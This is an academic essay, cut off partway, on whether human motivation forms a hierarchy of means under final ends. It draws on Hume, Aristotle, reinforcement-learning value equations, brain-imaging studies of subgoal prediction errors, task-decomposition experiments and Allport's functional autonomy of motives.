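# Is human motivation a hierarchy of means serving final ends?

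## What the hierarchy view claims and how it can be tested

Motivation is whatever starts, steers and sustains a person's activity. Philosophers and psychologists often picture it as a structure of purposes. People want most things as means, because they expect them to bring about something else they want. They want a few things for their own sake, and these are their final ends. The hierarchy view holds that human motivation consists of means arranged under a few final ends. This view combines several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

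In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could never give a reason for hating pain. The man might also say that he needs health for his work, which earns him money to buy pleasure. A single means, health, can therefore serve two ends at once. Hume thought people also want virtue for its own sake. He argued that the questions must stop somewhere because the chain of wanting one thing for the sake of another cannot go on forever.

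Some two thousand years earlier, Aristotle had begun the *Nicomachean Ethics* with examples from the crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, which, like other military activities, serves strategy. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would never end and "our desire would be empty and vain". He then wrote of a single chief good, which he later identified with happiness.

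At most, this argument shows that every chain of purposes stops somewhere, not that they all stop at the same place. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives a parallel example: every father has a child, but no one child belongs to all fathers. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accused Aristotle of inferring the second claim from the first. Scholars still disagree about whether he did. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, counts Ackrill and Geach among the accusers, and Irwin, Kenny and Kraut among those who think Aristotle may only have been supposing a single end, without claiming to prove it. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) offers a newer defence based on the wording of one manuscript. The dispute matters little for a theory of motivation, because the hierarchy view requires only a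 few stopping places, and Aristotle himself allowed, a few pages later, that there might be more than one.

Vranas points out a less familiar gap that matters more here. A chain can be finite and still never stop if it runs in a circle, as when someone pursues *a* because of *b*, *b* because of *c*, and *c* because of *a*. So Aristotle cannot show that chains stop just by ruling out an infinite series. It is also unclear why an endless series would make desire empty. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, thinks this step looks false as it stands but becomes plausible when read as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. That seems right, and it makes how chains end a question for observation.

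### Wanting something for itself

Aristotle sorted the things people choose by how far they choose them for their own sake. People choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for the sake of happiness too, but "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". Happiness is the only thing they never choose for the sake of something else. We can use his remark about the second group as a test by taking away a thing's consequences and seeing whether the person still wants it. Vranas borrows another commentator's example of a cellist who plays both for the sake of playing and for the sake of the quartet. Playing is a final end for the cellist even though it is also a means.

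Psychologists use a related term, intrinsic motivation, for doing an activity for its own sake. They usually measure it by recording what people do when they are free to choose and no reward is on offer. The term overlaps with "final end" but isn't equivalent, because a final end can be a state, such as freedom from pain, rather than an activity. The measure is also ambiguous. Suppose someone plays basketball every lunch break, unpaid, because they enjoy it. A questioner following Hume could ask why they play and be told "for the pleasure". The free-choice measure shows that the player needs no outside reward, but it cannot show whether the game or the pleasure is the final end.

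### Six claims and what would count against them

The first claim is *termination*, that every chain of "for the sake of" stops at a final end. A counterexample would be a chain that runs out, where the person can give no further reason but does not want the last item for itself. Such cases may be fairly common. Anscombe held that there would be no intentional action if people only ever answered "For no particular reason" when asked why they act. Her view still allows that answer occasionally, and someone doodling in a meeting might well give it.

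The second claim, *transmission*, is that a means is worth only what a person expects it to contribute to their ends, so it loses that worth when they learn it no longer contributes. As Hume put it, people who cared nothing for an end would care nothing for the means to it. A person who still wants the means after learning that it no longer serves the end would be evidence against this claim. But an experimenter would need to rule out other explanations, since the person may not have absorbed the news yet, or the means may have served a second end that nobody asked about.

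*No loops* is the claim that nothing is a means to itself through a chain of other things. Someone who wants confidence in order to achieve things, and wants to achieve things in order to feel confident, would be a counterexample. Either this claim or termination can hold without the other. If this person also wants achievement for itself, their reasons reach a final end, but the loop is still there. An endless chain would break termination without containing any loop.

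Final ends can also conflict. The *one scale* claim is that people rank or weigh their final ends consistently, so that they settle the same conflict the same way each time. If a person faced the same options with the same information and chose differently, that would be evidence against the claim. The reversals would need to have a pattern, though, because anyone close to indifferent will waver, and so a single reversal proves little.

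*Stability* is the claim that a person has the same ends, with the same weights, across situations. A change of setting counts against this claim only if it alters which end the person acts on without altering the consequences of each action. A change of means is not enough, because someone who runs in summer and swims in winter may have the same end all year.

The last claim, *causation*, is that the ends produce the action and are not merely read into it afterwards. It fails if people fluently explain their choices by ends that could not have influenced them. It gains support if changing the end changes the behaviour, and some experiments test this. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018), a review of research on goals, describes one in which people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them took more of them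 over the next two weeks than people who did not. In another, fundraising callers who read stories about how their job helped others collected more pledges and more money for up to a month afterwards. These results favour causation, though perhaps not by much, since thinking about vitamins also reminds people to take them.

Any of the six claims can be false while others are true. A woman whose two final ends are her research and her children may settle the same conflict between them differently on different days, yet her means still get all their worth from those two ends, and her chains of means still stop. Or she may weigh the two ends consistently at home and consistently at the laboratory, but with different weights in each place, in which case the stability claim fails. The causation claim could fail even if the other five were true of the account people give of themselves, because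 something outside that loop-free hierarchy could be what moved them to act.

Whenever somebody pursues a thing with no visible purpose, a defender of the hierarchy view can add that thing to the list of final ends. Nothing could then count against termination or transmission, but the list would soon stop being short, and the view would no longer predict anything because it could explain any action by adding a new end. So the tests are fair only if researchers fix the final ends before observing the behaviour, or have independent evidence for any end they add later.

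### The worth of a means in numbers

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards, contains an exact version of transmission. It separates two quantities that everyday talk runs together. Reward is what a state gives in itself. Value is that reward plus the discounted reward expected to follow. For a chain in which each state leads to exactly one next state,

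V(now) = r(now) + γV(next)

Here r(now) is the reward of the present state, V(next) is the value of the next state, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

Suppose that in the first link of Hume's chain, where exercise leads to health, health is wanted for itself. Health gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it, exercise gives no reward, and γ is 0.9. Health then has a value of 1, and exercise has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If buying running shoes leads to exercise, the shoes have a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose the person learns that exercise will do nothing for their condition. The reward of health has not changed, but exercise no longer leads to it, so the value of exercise drops from 0.9 to 0, and the value of the shoes also drops to 0.

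If the person also likes exercising, and exercise has a reward of 0.3 of its own, then its value is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 while the link holds and 0.3 after it is cut. Aristotle's test works the same way, because the value that remains after the cut is the part the person wanted for its own sake. So if exercise keeps some value after the cut, that isn't evidence against transmission unless we know how much reward exercise gave of its own to begin with.

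One can also put Aristotle's worry about infinity into this form. Imagine an endless chain of states, none of which gives any reward. Each state's value is 0.9 times the next one's, so the first state's value is only about 0.005 times the value of the state fifty steps later. Provided that values cannot grow without limit, the first state's value must be 0, which is a fair translation of "empty". But if every step gives a reward of 0.1, the endless chain is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, as much as health in the example. The first chain is therefore empty because it lacks any reward, regardless of its length. The same is true of a circle of states.

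The equation assumes that all rewards sit on one scale and stay fixed from one occasion to the next. It therefore cannot be evidence for either of these parts of the hierarchy view. It does not need the no-loops claim. A theorist can also fit reward values to a person's choices without knowing what went on in their head, so the fit alone does not show what caused the choices.

### Three things called a hierarchy

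Psychologists use the word "hierarchy" for at least three orderings, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. In an ordering by purpose, the lower item is a means to the higher. An ordering by abstraction runs from specific goals to broad ones. An ordering by priority ranks what comes first when a person cannot have everything, as in Abraham Maslow's ranking of needs.

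Höchli and colleagues use all three together. They distinguish subordinate goals ("do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon"), intermediate goals ("be in good physical shape") and superordinate goals ("be healthy") by level of abstraction. They add that lower goals are means to higher ones and that higher goals are more important. The three orderings agree in the health example, which may explain why it is so popular.

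A more specific goal is not always a means to a more general one. Holding a door for a stranger is an instance of kindness rather than a means that later produces it, so there is no causal link between the two for an experimenter to break. A person may want to hear a particular song for its own sake, though that is a very concrete goal, while many people want financial security, a broad goal, only for what it protects. *Means-End Relations* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2002) mentions a furniture buyer whose reasoning runs from the abstract to the concrete, valuing a brand's prestige because it guarantees a nice colour of wood. A means can also take priority over something wanted for its own sake. Someone choking at a concert wants air before music, even if they want air only to go on living and the music for itself.

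The six claims are about how purposes are ordered, and two of them, one scale and stability, also concern priority. None is about abstraction. Showing that people can arrange their goals from broad to specific therefore does little to support the hierarchy view unless someone also shows that the specific goals get their worth from the broad ones.

### Who relies on the picture, and why asking is not enough

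Psychologists who study goals use the hierarchy view to explain persistence and to advise people on setting goals. Cognitive scientists build it into models of planning, where an agent breaks a long task into routines, called options, and learns each one using an internal signal for reaching its subgoal, called a pseudo-reward. Decision theorists need something like a single scale of value, but not the chains of means and ends. They describe a person by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and they value an action by the outcomes it may lead to.

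Market researchers have turned Hume's questioning into a standard method. In a laddering interview, the interviewer starts from a product feature and repeatedly asks, "Why is that important to you?" Van Rekom and Wierenga quote one airline passenger's ladder from an early study. It went from the type of aircraft to more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem. Researchers combine such ladders into a chart called a hierarchical value map.

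The interview would produce ladders whatever was in the passenger's mind, because each question asks for something further up. In the strictest version of the method, every answer has to be more abstract than the last. Van Rekom and Wierenga apply this point to a study of people trying to lose weight. Its researchers had ordered the goals from concrete to abstract, found that most of the links ran upwards, and concluded that the structure was strongly hierarchical. But the respondents had been given little chance to answer in the other direction. Some of the links ran downwards anyway, and on this reading those are the ones that need explaining. When van Rekom and Wierenga analysed two data sets for symmetry, they found that people who call A a means to B also tend to call B a means to A (*On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, 2007).

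These links are between concepts, so they don't show that motives themselves run both ways. One person may think that looks bring self-esteem and another that self-esteem brings looks, yet each may have a well-ordered ladder of means and ends. Interviews also record only what people can put into words, so they cannot test causation, and the other answers are much less interesting without it. A stronger test is to change something in the situation, such as the reward, the link between means and end, or the setting, and see what the person or animal does.

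Nine cases, most of them experiments, bear on the six claims in this way. No experiment tests termination alone, but it comes up when people do something with no further purpose in mind, as small children do when they draw, and when purposes form a circle.

| Case | Claim it mainly tests | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery game and the brain's response to subgoals | Transmission | Does the brain register a subgoal separately from the goal it serves? |
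| The former sailor and the miser | Transmission | Can a person go on wanting a means after its purpose has gone? |
| Nursery-school children rewarded for drawing | Stability, termination | Does an activity that children do for its own sake stay that way once it earns a reward? |
| Children who take the harder path in play | Transmission | Do people always prefer the cheaper means to the same end? |
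| Rats pulled between food and shock | One scale | Does a single weighing settle the conflict? |
| Starving volunteers and Maslow's order of needs | One scale | Do the more basic needs come first, in a fixed order? |
| Hurried seminarians | Stability | Does being in a hurry change which ends people act on? |
| Identical stockings and swapped photographs | Causation | Do the reasons people give describe what moved them? |
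| Preferences and purposes that run in circles | No loops, one scale | Can a ranking, or a chain of purposes, come back to where it began? |

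## A delivery game that looks for subgoals in the brain

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a subgoal with adding cream to coffee, which brings the drinker closer to the first sip but isn't rewarding in itself. On the hierarchy view, the drinker wants the cream only for the sake of the sip. But the drinker must also keep track of the cream separately, or they would not notice a spill until the coffee tasted wrong. The researchers looked for this separate tracking in the brains of people playing a simple video game, and then tested whether players wanted the subgoal for itself. Together the two results are probably the best experimental support for the hierarchy view, although later experiments have complicated both.

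### Learning from prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it tries to find the policy that brings the most discounted reward. The earlier example of exercise and health assumed a person who already knew what exercise was worth. A learner has to estimate such values and correct the estimates from experience, using the reward prediction error:

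error = r(now) + γV(next) − V(now)

The first two terms estimate the value of the present state from what followed it. The last term is the agent's earlier estimate of that value. Suppose an agent values exercise at 0.5, but exercise leads to health, which has a value of 1. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the agent corrects the estimate by half of each error, it rises to 0.7, then to 0.8, and gradually approaches 0.9. At 0.9 the error is zero and there is nothing left to learn, because the agent already expects the health that follows. When things go worse than expected, the error is negative and the estimate falls.

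Most neuroscientists hold that brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons carry this signal, and they have found traces of it in several parts of the brain. Nearly all of that work used simple tasks, in which a single action led to a reward. Longer tasks add a difficulty, which *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making* (Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with a visitor who gets lost between a hotel and a conference. The visitor made a long series of choices, and arriving late doesn't show which of them to change. Hierarchical reinforcement learning eases the problem by grouping actions into routines, such as getting to the bus stop, and judging each action by whether it helped complete its routine.

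### Routines with rewards of their own

Sutton, Precup and Singh published the most widely used version of this idea in 1999. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes the three parts of each routine, or option. A starting condition specifies the states in which the agent may begin the option, a policy chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping condition gives the probability that it ends in each state. For a delivery driver, "fetch the package" could be an option. The driver may start it whenever the truck is empty, follows it by driving towards the package, and stops on reaching it.

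This definition does not give an option a purpose. Many researchers supply one by adding a pseudo-reward for reaching the subgoal, which the agent does not count as reward for the whole task. If it counted every pick-up as real reward, it might do better by repeatedly collecting and dropping a package than by ever delivering it.

The agent then learns at two levels. While the option runs, the agent checks after each move whether its progress toward the subgoal matches what it expected. The difference, called a pseudo-reward prediction error or subgoal error for short, adjusts the moves within the option. When the option ends, the agent computes an ordinary reward prediction error for the whole option. This task error adjusts how readily the agent will choose the option again. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn on the way to the package needs to change that turn. If the driver fetches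 the package without a mistake but nobody wants it, the driver needs to change the decision to fetch it.

Watching someone drive cannot show whether they are using options. A task has the Markov property if the present state contains everything that bears on what happens next. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues point out that every hierarchical policy in such a task has an equivalent flat policy, one without routines. The delivery driver's flat policy could be "if the truck is empty, move towards the package; if it is loaded, move towards the house". This rule produces the same route without a subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues add that an agent can always express the best possible policy using only single actions.

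Options help an agent learn and plan, because a few decisions about routines can replace hundreds of decisions about single steps, but they don't let it do anything it couldn't do without them. People could take the same route with or without options, so the route doesn't show whether they use them. An experimenter has to look instead at how people learn, plan or react to surprises, and Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked at reactions to surprises.

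### A package that jumps

In the game, the player used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then on to a house. Each joystick movement shifted the truck a fixed distance, and the truck then turned to face a random direction. Players had to steer as if they were sitting at its wheel, so pushing right could send the truck left across the screen. Each step took some thought, which gave players a reason to prefer short trips.

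On some trials the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. Most jumps would change the length of the whole trip and so cause a task error. The researchers needed jumps that changed the distance to the package but not the length of the whole trip, so the package had to land on a particular ellipse. If you pin the ends of a loose string to the truck and the house and pull it taut with a pencil, the pencil draws such an ellipse as it moves. The trip from the truck to the pencil and on to the house is always as long as the string. A package that jumps from one point on the ellipse to another can therefore end up nearer to the truck or farther from it while the length of the whole trip stays the same.

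Suppose the package is 4 steps from the truck and the house is 6 steps beyond the package. Delivery gives a reward of 1, reaching the package gives a pseudo-reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The value of the whole task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The subgoal has a separate value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. If the truck takes an ordinary step towards the package, the subgoal value rises to 0.729, but the agent expected this rise, since 0.9 × 0.729 is about 0.656. There is no error at either level.

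Now the package jumps, and the distances become 6 and 4. The whole trip is still 10 steps, so the task value stays at 0.349 and there is no task error. But the subgoal value falls from 0.656 to 0.531 (0.9⁶), which gives a subgoal error of about −0.125 if we treat the jump as taking no time. An agent that learned only from the final reward would have no error signal when the package jumped. The table gives the same calculation for other jumps.

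| Jump | Truck to package | Package to house | Change in task value | Change in subgoal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther package, same trip | 6 | 4 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Closer package, same trip | 2 | 8 | 0 | +0.154 |
| Mirror jump | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer trip | 4 | 8 | −0.066 | 0 |
| Shorter trip | 4 | 4 | +0.082 | 0 |

The mirror jump is the control. It moves the package to the matching point on the other side of the line between truck and house, so both distances stay the same. The player still sees the package move and has to change direction, but neither kind of error should occur. If the brain responds differently to a farther jump than to a mirror jump, the difference cannot come just from seeing the package jump.

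### What the recordings showed

Nine people played for an hour while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps with electroencephalography (EEG). They earned 10 cents for each delivery and made about 190 on average. The package jumped farther away on a third of the trials, made a mirror jump on another third and did not move on the rest. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after a farther jump, the voltage at an electrode on the crown of the head was more negative than after a mirror jump. Earlier studies had found a similar dip when people received bad news about a reward, but the dip in the delivery game peaked later.

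Thirty other people then played the game during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. This time the farther jumps varied in size. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted subgoal error. So did activity in the anterior insula, which often responds alongside the cingulate region to unexpected bad events. Both effects remained when the researchers controlled for how far the package had travelled across the screen. In a separate analysis of smaller structures that other studies had linked to bad news about rewards, they found a response in the habenula and the right amygdala but none in the nucleus accumbens.

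The nucleus accumbens responds more reliably to good news, so the researchers scanned 14 more people, this time using jumps that brought the package closer. In this group, only the right nucleus accumbens responded.

The experiment with 30 people provides the strongest evidence, because the response grew with the size of the error, as the theory predicts. A response on one side of the brain in 14 people is weak evidence. It is also generally hard to infer a process from the location of a brain response, and the anterior cingulate responds to conflict and mistakes too. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues found that the EEG effect remained after they controlled for accuracy and speed. They also tested whether it merely reflected a shift of attention by comparing all jumps with trials on which the package stayed put. Jumps made the signal at the same electrode more positive, whereas subgoal errors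 made it more negative.

### Would people pay for the package?

A simpler explanation could account for all of this. If players found reaching the package rewarding in itself, a farther jump would delay a real reward and cause an ordinary prediction error, with no need for a special subgoal signal. The players would then have two final ends, at least within the game.

In a test of this, 22 people played a version without jumps. At the start of each trial, the player chose which of two packages to deliver. Suppose both trips take 10 steps, but one package is 4 steps away and the other 6. Someone who cares only about delivery should be indifferent, since each choice is worth 0.349. If picking up a package had a real reward of, say, 0.2, the nearer one would be worth 0.349 + 0.2 × 0.656 = 0.480 and the farther one 0.349 + 0.2 × 0.531 = 0.455. The player should then tend to choose the nearer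 package.

The players showed no such preference. The length of the whole trip strongly influenced their choices (p < 0.001), but the distance to the package had no detectable influence (p = 0.43), even when the two trips were about equally long. A p-value of 0.43 doesn't prove that an effect is zero, but the estimated effect was also very close to zero, at −0.16 against −7.6 for the whole trip. When the researchers fitted two models to each person's choices, the one with no reward for the package did better than the one with such a reward, by a factor of about four on average.

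This result supports transmission. The package was worth fetching only because it led to the house, and reaching it sooner added nothing unless the delivery also came sooner. The brain recordings show that the brain nevertheless represented the subgoal separately. Both findings are needed because a flat policy could explain just the choices, and a second final end could explain just the brain responses.

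The two halves of the evidence are less closely connected than they seem, because they came from different people. Those who made the choices never saw a package jump and were not scanned. Two thirds of the main choice trials also ended as soon as the player had chosen, so most choices led to neither a pick-up nor a delivery. People may well judge packages less emotionally when they are not about to drive to one.

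### Later tests of the subgoal signal

Diuk and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical learning induces two simultaneous, but separable, prediction errors in human basal ganglia*, used a different task that produced prediction errors at two levels at the same moment. They found that the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, responded to both. This agreed with the theory, in which the two kinds of learning run side by side. Others have taken the framework beyond human brain imaging. Chiang and Wallis (2018), for example, recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

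In 2019, members of the original team returned to the delivery game in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*. Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package sometimes jumped closer. When it did, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, the broad region in which they also placed the 2011 cingulate result. But in 2011, activity there had risen when the package jumped *farther away*. If jumps in both directions raise activity, the region is probably responding to how surprising the jump is rather than to whether it helps.

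A learner cannot use a signal without a plus or minus sign to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate. Such a signal might still control how much attention the learner pays or how fast they learn, which is the interpretation Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues now favour. The brain may still monitor the package, but the evidence that this region assigns it a pseudo-reward, in the theory's exact sense, is weaker than it seemed in 2011.

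The nucleus accumbens did not respond this time, in a scan of twice as many people as the earlier one. The 2019 paper describes this lack of response as agreeing with the 2011 results, but in 2011 the team reported a response on the right side to this same kind of jump. The 2019 result is better counted as a failure to replicate that response.

Along the ellipse, the length of the whole trip stays the same, so when the package moves closer to the truck, it also moves farther from the house. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the region might therefore be tracking the distance between subgoal and goal instead of the distance to the subgoal. The result would still be hierarchical, because the player would still be dividing the task at the package.

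In their next experiment, they scanned 40 people while the package jumped to places that changed both the distance to it and the length of the whole trip. The two changes were only modestly correlated, so their effects could be told apart. They expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both, but it responded only to the change in the whole trip. Even at a lenient statistical threshold, they found no response there to the change in distance to the package, which was the subgoal.

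One possible explanation is a lack of statistical power, since the two changes had a correlation of 0.31 and were hard to separate. The researchers lean towards an explanation based on attention, in which people monitor the subgoal when nothing is happening to the goal and switch to the goal when it is at stake. The scoring may have encouraged this. Players in the new version lost points for any extra distance, unlike in the earlier games, so they were probably thinking about the length of the whole trip. Diuk's participants may have followed both levels because each had its own stimulus on the screen, whereas players of the delivery game had to work out both from a single jump.

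This result is consistent with the hierarchy view, because if a subgoal matters only for the sake of its goal, it makes sense to stop tracking it when the goal itself has moved. The result fits less well with the claim that learning always runs at both levels at once, although some hierarchical algorithms do not require that. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) supports the wider idea that the brain represents a task in several ways at once. It reports EEG evidence of several task representations, often active together, with different prediction errors. But two representations of a task need not be related as means and end.

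### Two keys that pay the same

Mas-Herrero and colleagues asked whether subgoals can sway choices even when reaching them brings no advantage. Participants chose between two keys, each of which might open a locked box that might contain money. The first key opened its box 70% of the time, but only 30% of the opened boxes contained money. The second opened its box 30% of the time, and 70% of the opened boxes contained money. Both keys so yielded money on 21% of trials. Opening the box was a subgoal because participants could not get money without it, and the first key opened its box more than twice as often as the second.

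If the means gets all its value from the money, people should be indifferent between the keys. The 20 people in the scanner chose the key that opened more boxes 58% of the time. Eight of them clearly preferred that key, and nobody clearly preferred the other. The preference also grew with experience, from 54% in the first half to 62% in the second. Only one key was available on two thirds of the trials, so everyone had plenty of experience with both. A new group of 19 people showed the same bias when abstract symbols replaced the keys and locks, so it doesn't depend on people having learned over a lifetime that opening boxes is good.

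The ventral striatum responded to both task errors and subgoal errors. People whose ventral striatum was relatively more sensitive to subgoal errors also more strongly preferred the key that opened more boxes. This correlation among 20 people cannot show which came first, but it connects the brain signal to their choices, which the delivery game had not done.

Taken at face value, this is evidence against strict transmission, because opening the box seems to have had a little worth of its own. A wish to know the outcome early cannot explain the preference, because a box that stays locked reveals the outcome at once, and the less popular key left the box locked more often. Mas-Herrero and colleagues mention a link with sign-tracking, in which an animal is drawn to a signal that has come before food, sometimes even when the food is somewhere else.

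A more charitable explanation is that transmission still occurs but the learning is crude. Someone who had noticed only that opened boxes sometimes yield money and locked ones never do would give every opened box the same value. Averaged over the two keys, 42% of opened boxes contained money. On that estimate, the first key would seem to yield money 0.7 × 0.42, or about 29%, of the time, and the second 0.3 × 0.42, or about 13%. The person would then prefer the first key entirely for the sake of the money. People should have learned the difference between the boxes with practice, so the growth of the preference with experience is some evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

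The bias also cost participants nothing, as the researchers stress. When two options are equally good, a very small extra attraction can tip the choice. A more telling experiment would raise the payment on the less popular key and measure how much money people give up for the pleasure of opening boxes. If they give up almost none, transmission is a good approximation.

The results of the delivery game and the key game may be compatible. In the delivery game, all the distances were on the screen and players could compare them directly. In the key game, people had to learn from feedback over many trials, and pseudo-rewards are supposed to affect that kind of learning. So a subgoal may be more likely to acquire some value of its own when people learn by trial and error than when they can see the whole task. None of these studies compared the two conditions directly.

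### Where subgoals come from

The delivery game has an obvious subgoal, because the player must fetch the package before delivering it, but everyday tasks can usually be divided in many ways. One family of theories starts from bottlenecks, places that connect otherwise separate regions, like a bridge between two halves of a town. Solway and colleagues (2014) derived bottlenecks from a principle of compression. On their account, the best way to divide a set of tasks is the one that gives the shortest description of all the best solutions, when solutions to the parts can be reused.

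Participants in their experiments learned small networks of places. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) summarises the findings. When asked to choose the most useful place for a bus stop, participants overwhelmingly chose a bottleneck. In another experiment, they tended to name the bottleneck first when listing the places along a route. In a further experiment, they were quicker to confirm that a place lay on the best route when it was a bottleneck.

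Correa and colleagues offer a different reason for having subgoals, that they reduce the computation needed for planning. Their example is someone who leaves work for a post office they rarely visit. The café where they buy coffee every morning is between the two. Finding a way to the café is easy, and so is finding a way from there to the post office, so the person makes the café a subgoal even though they don't want coffee.

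Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put this into a formula with three layers. The lowest gives the worth of planning a route from a place s to a subgoal z:

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × (−|π| − t)

Here π is a route that the planning method might find, |π| is its length, t is the time spent finding it, and P is the probability of that route and that time. The sum is an average over everything the method might do. Both the walking and the thinking count as costs, at the same rate. The middle layer chooses the best subgoal on the way to a goal g:

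V(s) = max [R(s, z) + V(z)]

The agent chooses whichever available subgoal, or the goal itself, makes this total highest. The goal has a value of 0, and everywhere else has a negative value, which is the penalty still to come. The top layer averages V over all the trips a person might have to make in that environment. A set of subgoals is good if this average is high.

Breadth-first search, a simple planning method, examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. In a small grid from the 2020 paper, it examined 49 squares when it searched for the goal directly, and 26 when it had the best single subgoal. The subgoal helped because the number of squares within reach grows quickly with distance, so two short searches cover less ground than one long search. But a subgoal hinders an agent that wanders at random, since the agent might otherwise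 have stumbled on the goal without passing through the subgoal.

Nearly all theories predict the same subgoals when a network has a conspicuous bottleneck, so testing between them requires networks without one. Correa and colleagues generated all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places and randomly chose 30 from those suitable for their experiment. Each person learned one network by making 60 trips. The places appeared in random positions around a circle so that people couldn't navigate by the map's appearance. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, the researchers kept the 806 who had learned to find reasonably efficient routes. After the learning trips, participants planned trips and chose a place they would visit along the way. They were also asked directly which place they would set as a subgoal and, last, which place they would pick for instant teleportation.

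Among the theories derived from a general principle, the planning-cost theory predicted the answers best, ahead of Solway's compression theory and another that divides a network into densely connected regions. A simple rule of thumb did better than any of them. It selects places with high betweenness centrality, meaning those that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. This rule yields subgoals similar to the planning-cost theory's, and the researchers suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut. But calculating betweenness centrality exactly would require finding the best routes between all pairs of places, which they acknowledge their participants were probably not doing, so it remains open how people arrive at their subgoals.

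These answers have the same weakness as the laddering interviews in the previous section. When asked for a place to visit along the way, people could not choose the start or the goal, so everyone had to name an intermediate place whether or not they had thought of one. During the trips, a message had also told them that setting subgoals might help. The answers did have a small but real connection with behaviour. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random.

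Correa and colleagues found that no subgoal in the bus-stop network reduced the computation needed for breadth-first planning, yet people readily picked the bottleneck. People may recognise a place as central without using it to plan.

If the planning-cost theory is roughly right, it supports the hierarchy view in one respect, because a subgoal's value comes entirely from the trips it serves, including the thought it saves in planning them. But a subgoal in this sense has little to do with wanting. The café is a convenient place to divide a problem, and someone could organise all their planning this way and still have motives that conflict or change from day to day.

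### What the experiments take for granted

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues told the players what counted as success in their game, so nobody had to find out what they wanted or choose between delivering packages and doing something else. Delivery also wasn't a final end for the players in any ordinary sense, since they presumably did it for the money or to help with a study. The researchers note that their argument works just as well if delivery is only a secondary reward, something people value because of what it has led to before. The experiments can therefore show that a person treats one thing as a means to another, but not that a series of means ends in something the person wants for its own sake.

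The theory also assumes a single reward function. Klissarov and colleagues describe an agent that may have many options, and use many pseudo-rewards to learn them, but tries to maximise one number at the top. So the usual form of the theory, like the value equation earlier, assumes a single, stable scale of value. Theorists have dropped these assumptions in models of agents that choose their own reward function and in heterarchical models, which have no permanent top level. Later sections discuss both.

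Hierarchy does not always help an artificial agent, even when engineers are free to give it any hierarchy they like. Klissarov and colleagues report that a badly matched set of routines can slow learning or rule out the best solution, and that discovering a good set can take more experience than solving the task without one. For example, an agent with a fixed routine for opening doors may fail at a door that sticks. Hierarchy is useful when the agent will face many tasks that share parts. People do face such tasks, so it is plausible that they plan hierarchically, but we should expect them to do so only some of the time.

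Perhaps the most important omission is that participants in these experiments never lost their reason for wanting the means. The package always led to the house, and opening a box was always the only way to the money. Transmission's boldest prediction is about what happens when a means no longer leads to its end. One could test it by announcing halfway through the game that deliveries no longer counted, leaving the package on the screen, and seeing whether anyone still drove to fetch it.

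## The former sailor and the miser: means that become ends

A young man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Transmission predicts that the longing should have gone when he stopped needing the wages. The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave this example in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), along with that of a miser who perhaps learned thrift when he was poor and hoards more keenly as the years pass, though he no longer needs to. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous, meaning that they continue after their original purpose has gone.

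Most theories of motivation at the time traced adult motives back to a short list of early drives. The British psychologist William McDougall held that only the instincts could motivate people. On his theory, the parental instinct motivated a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother alike. Psychoanalysts traced an even wider range of interests to the sexual instinct. In effect, both theories were hierarchies in which a person's final ends are fixed at birth. Allport agreed that adult purposes have a history going back to infancy, but he denied that the early drives still power them, comparing those drives to a seed that no longer feeds the tree that grew from it.

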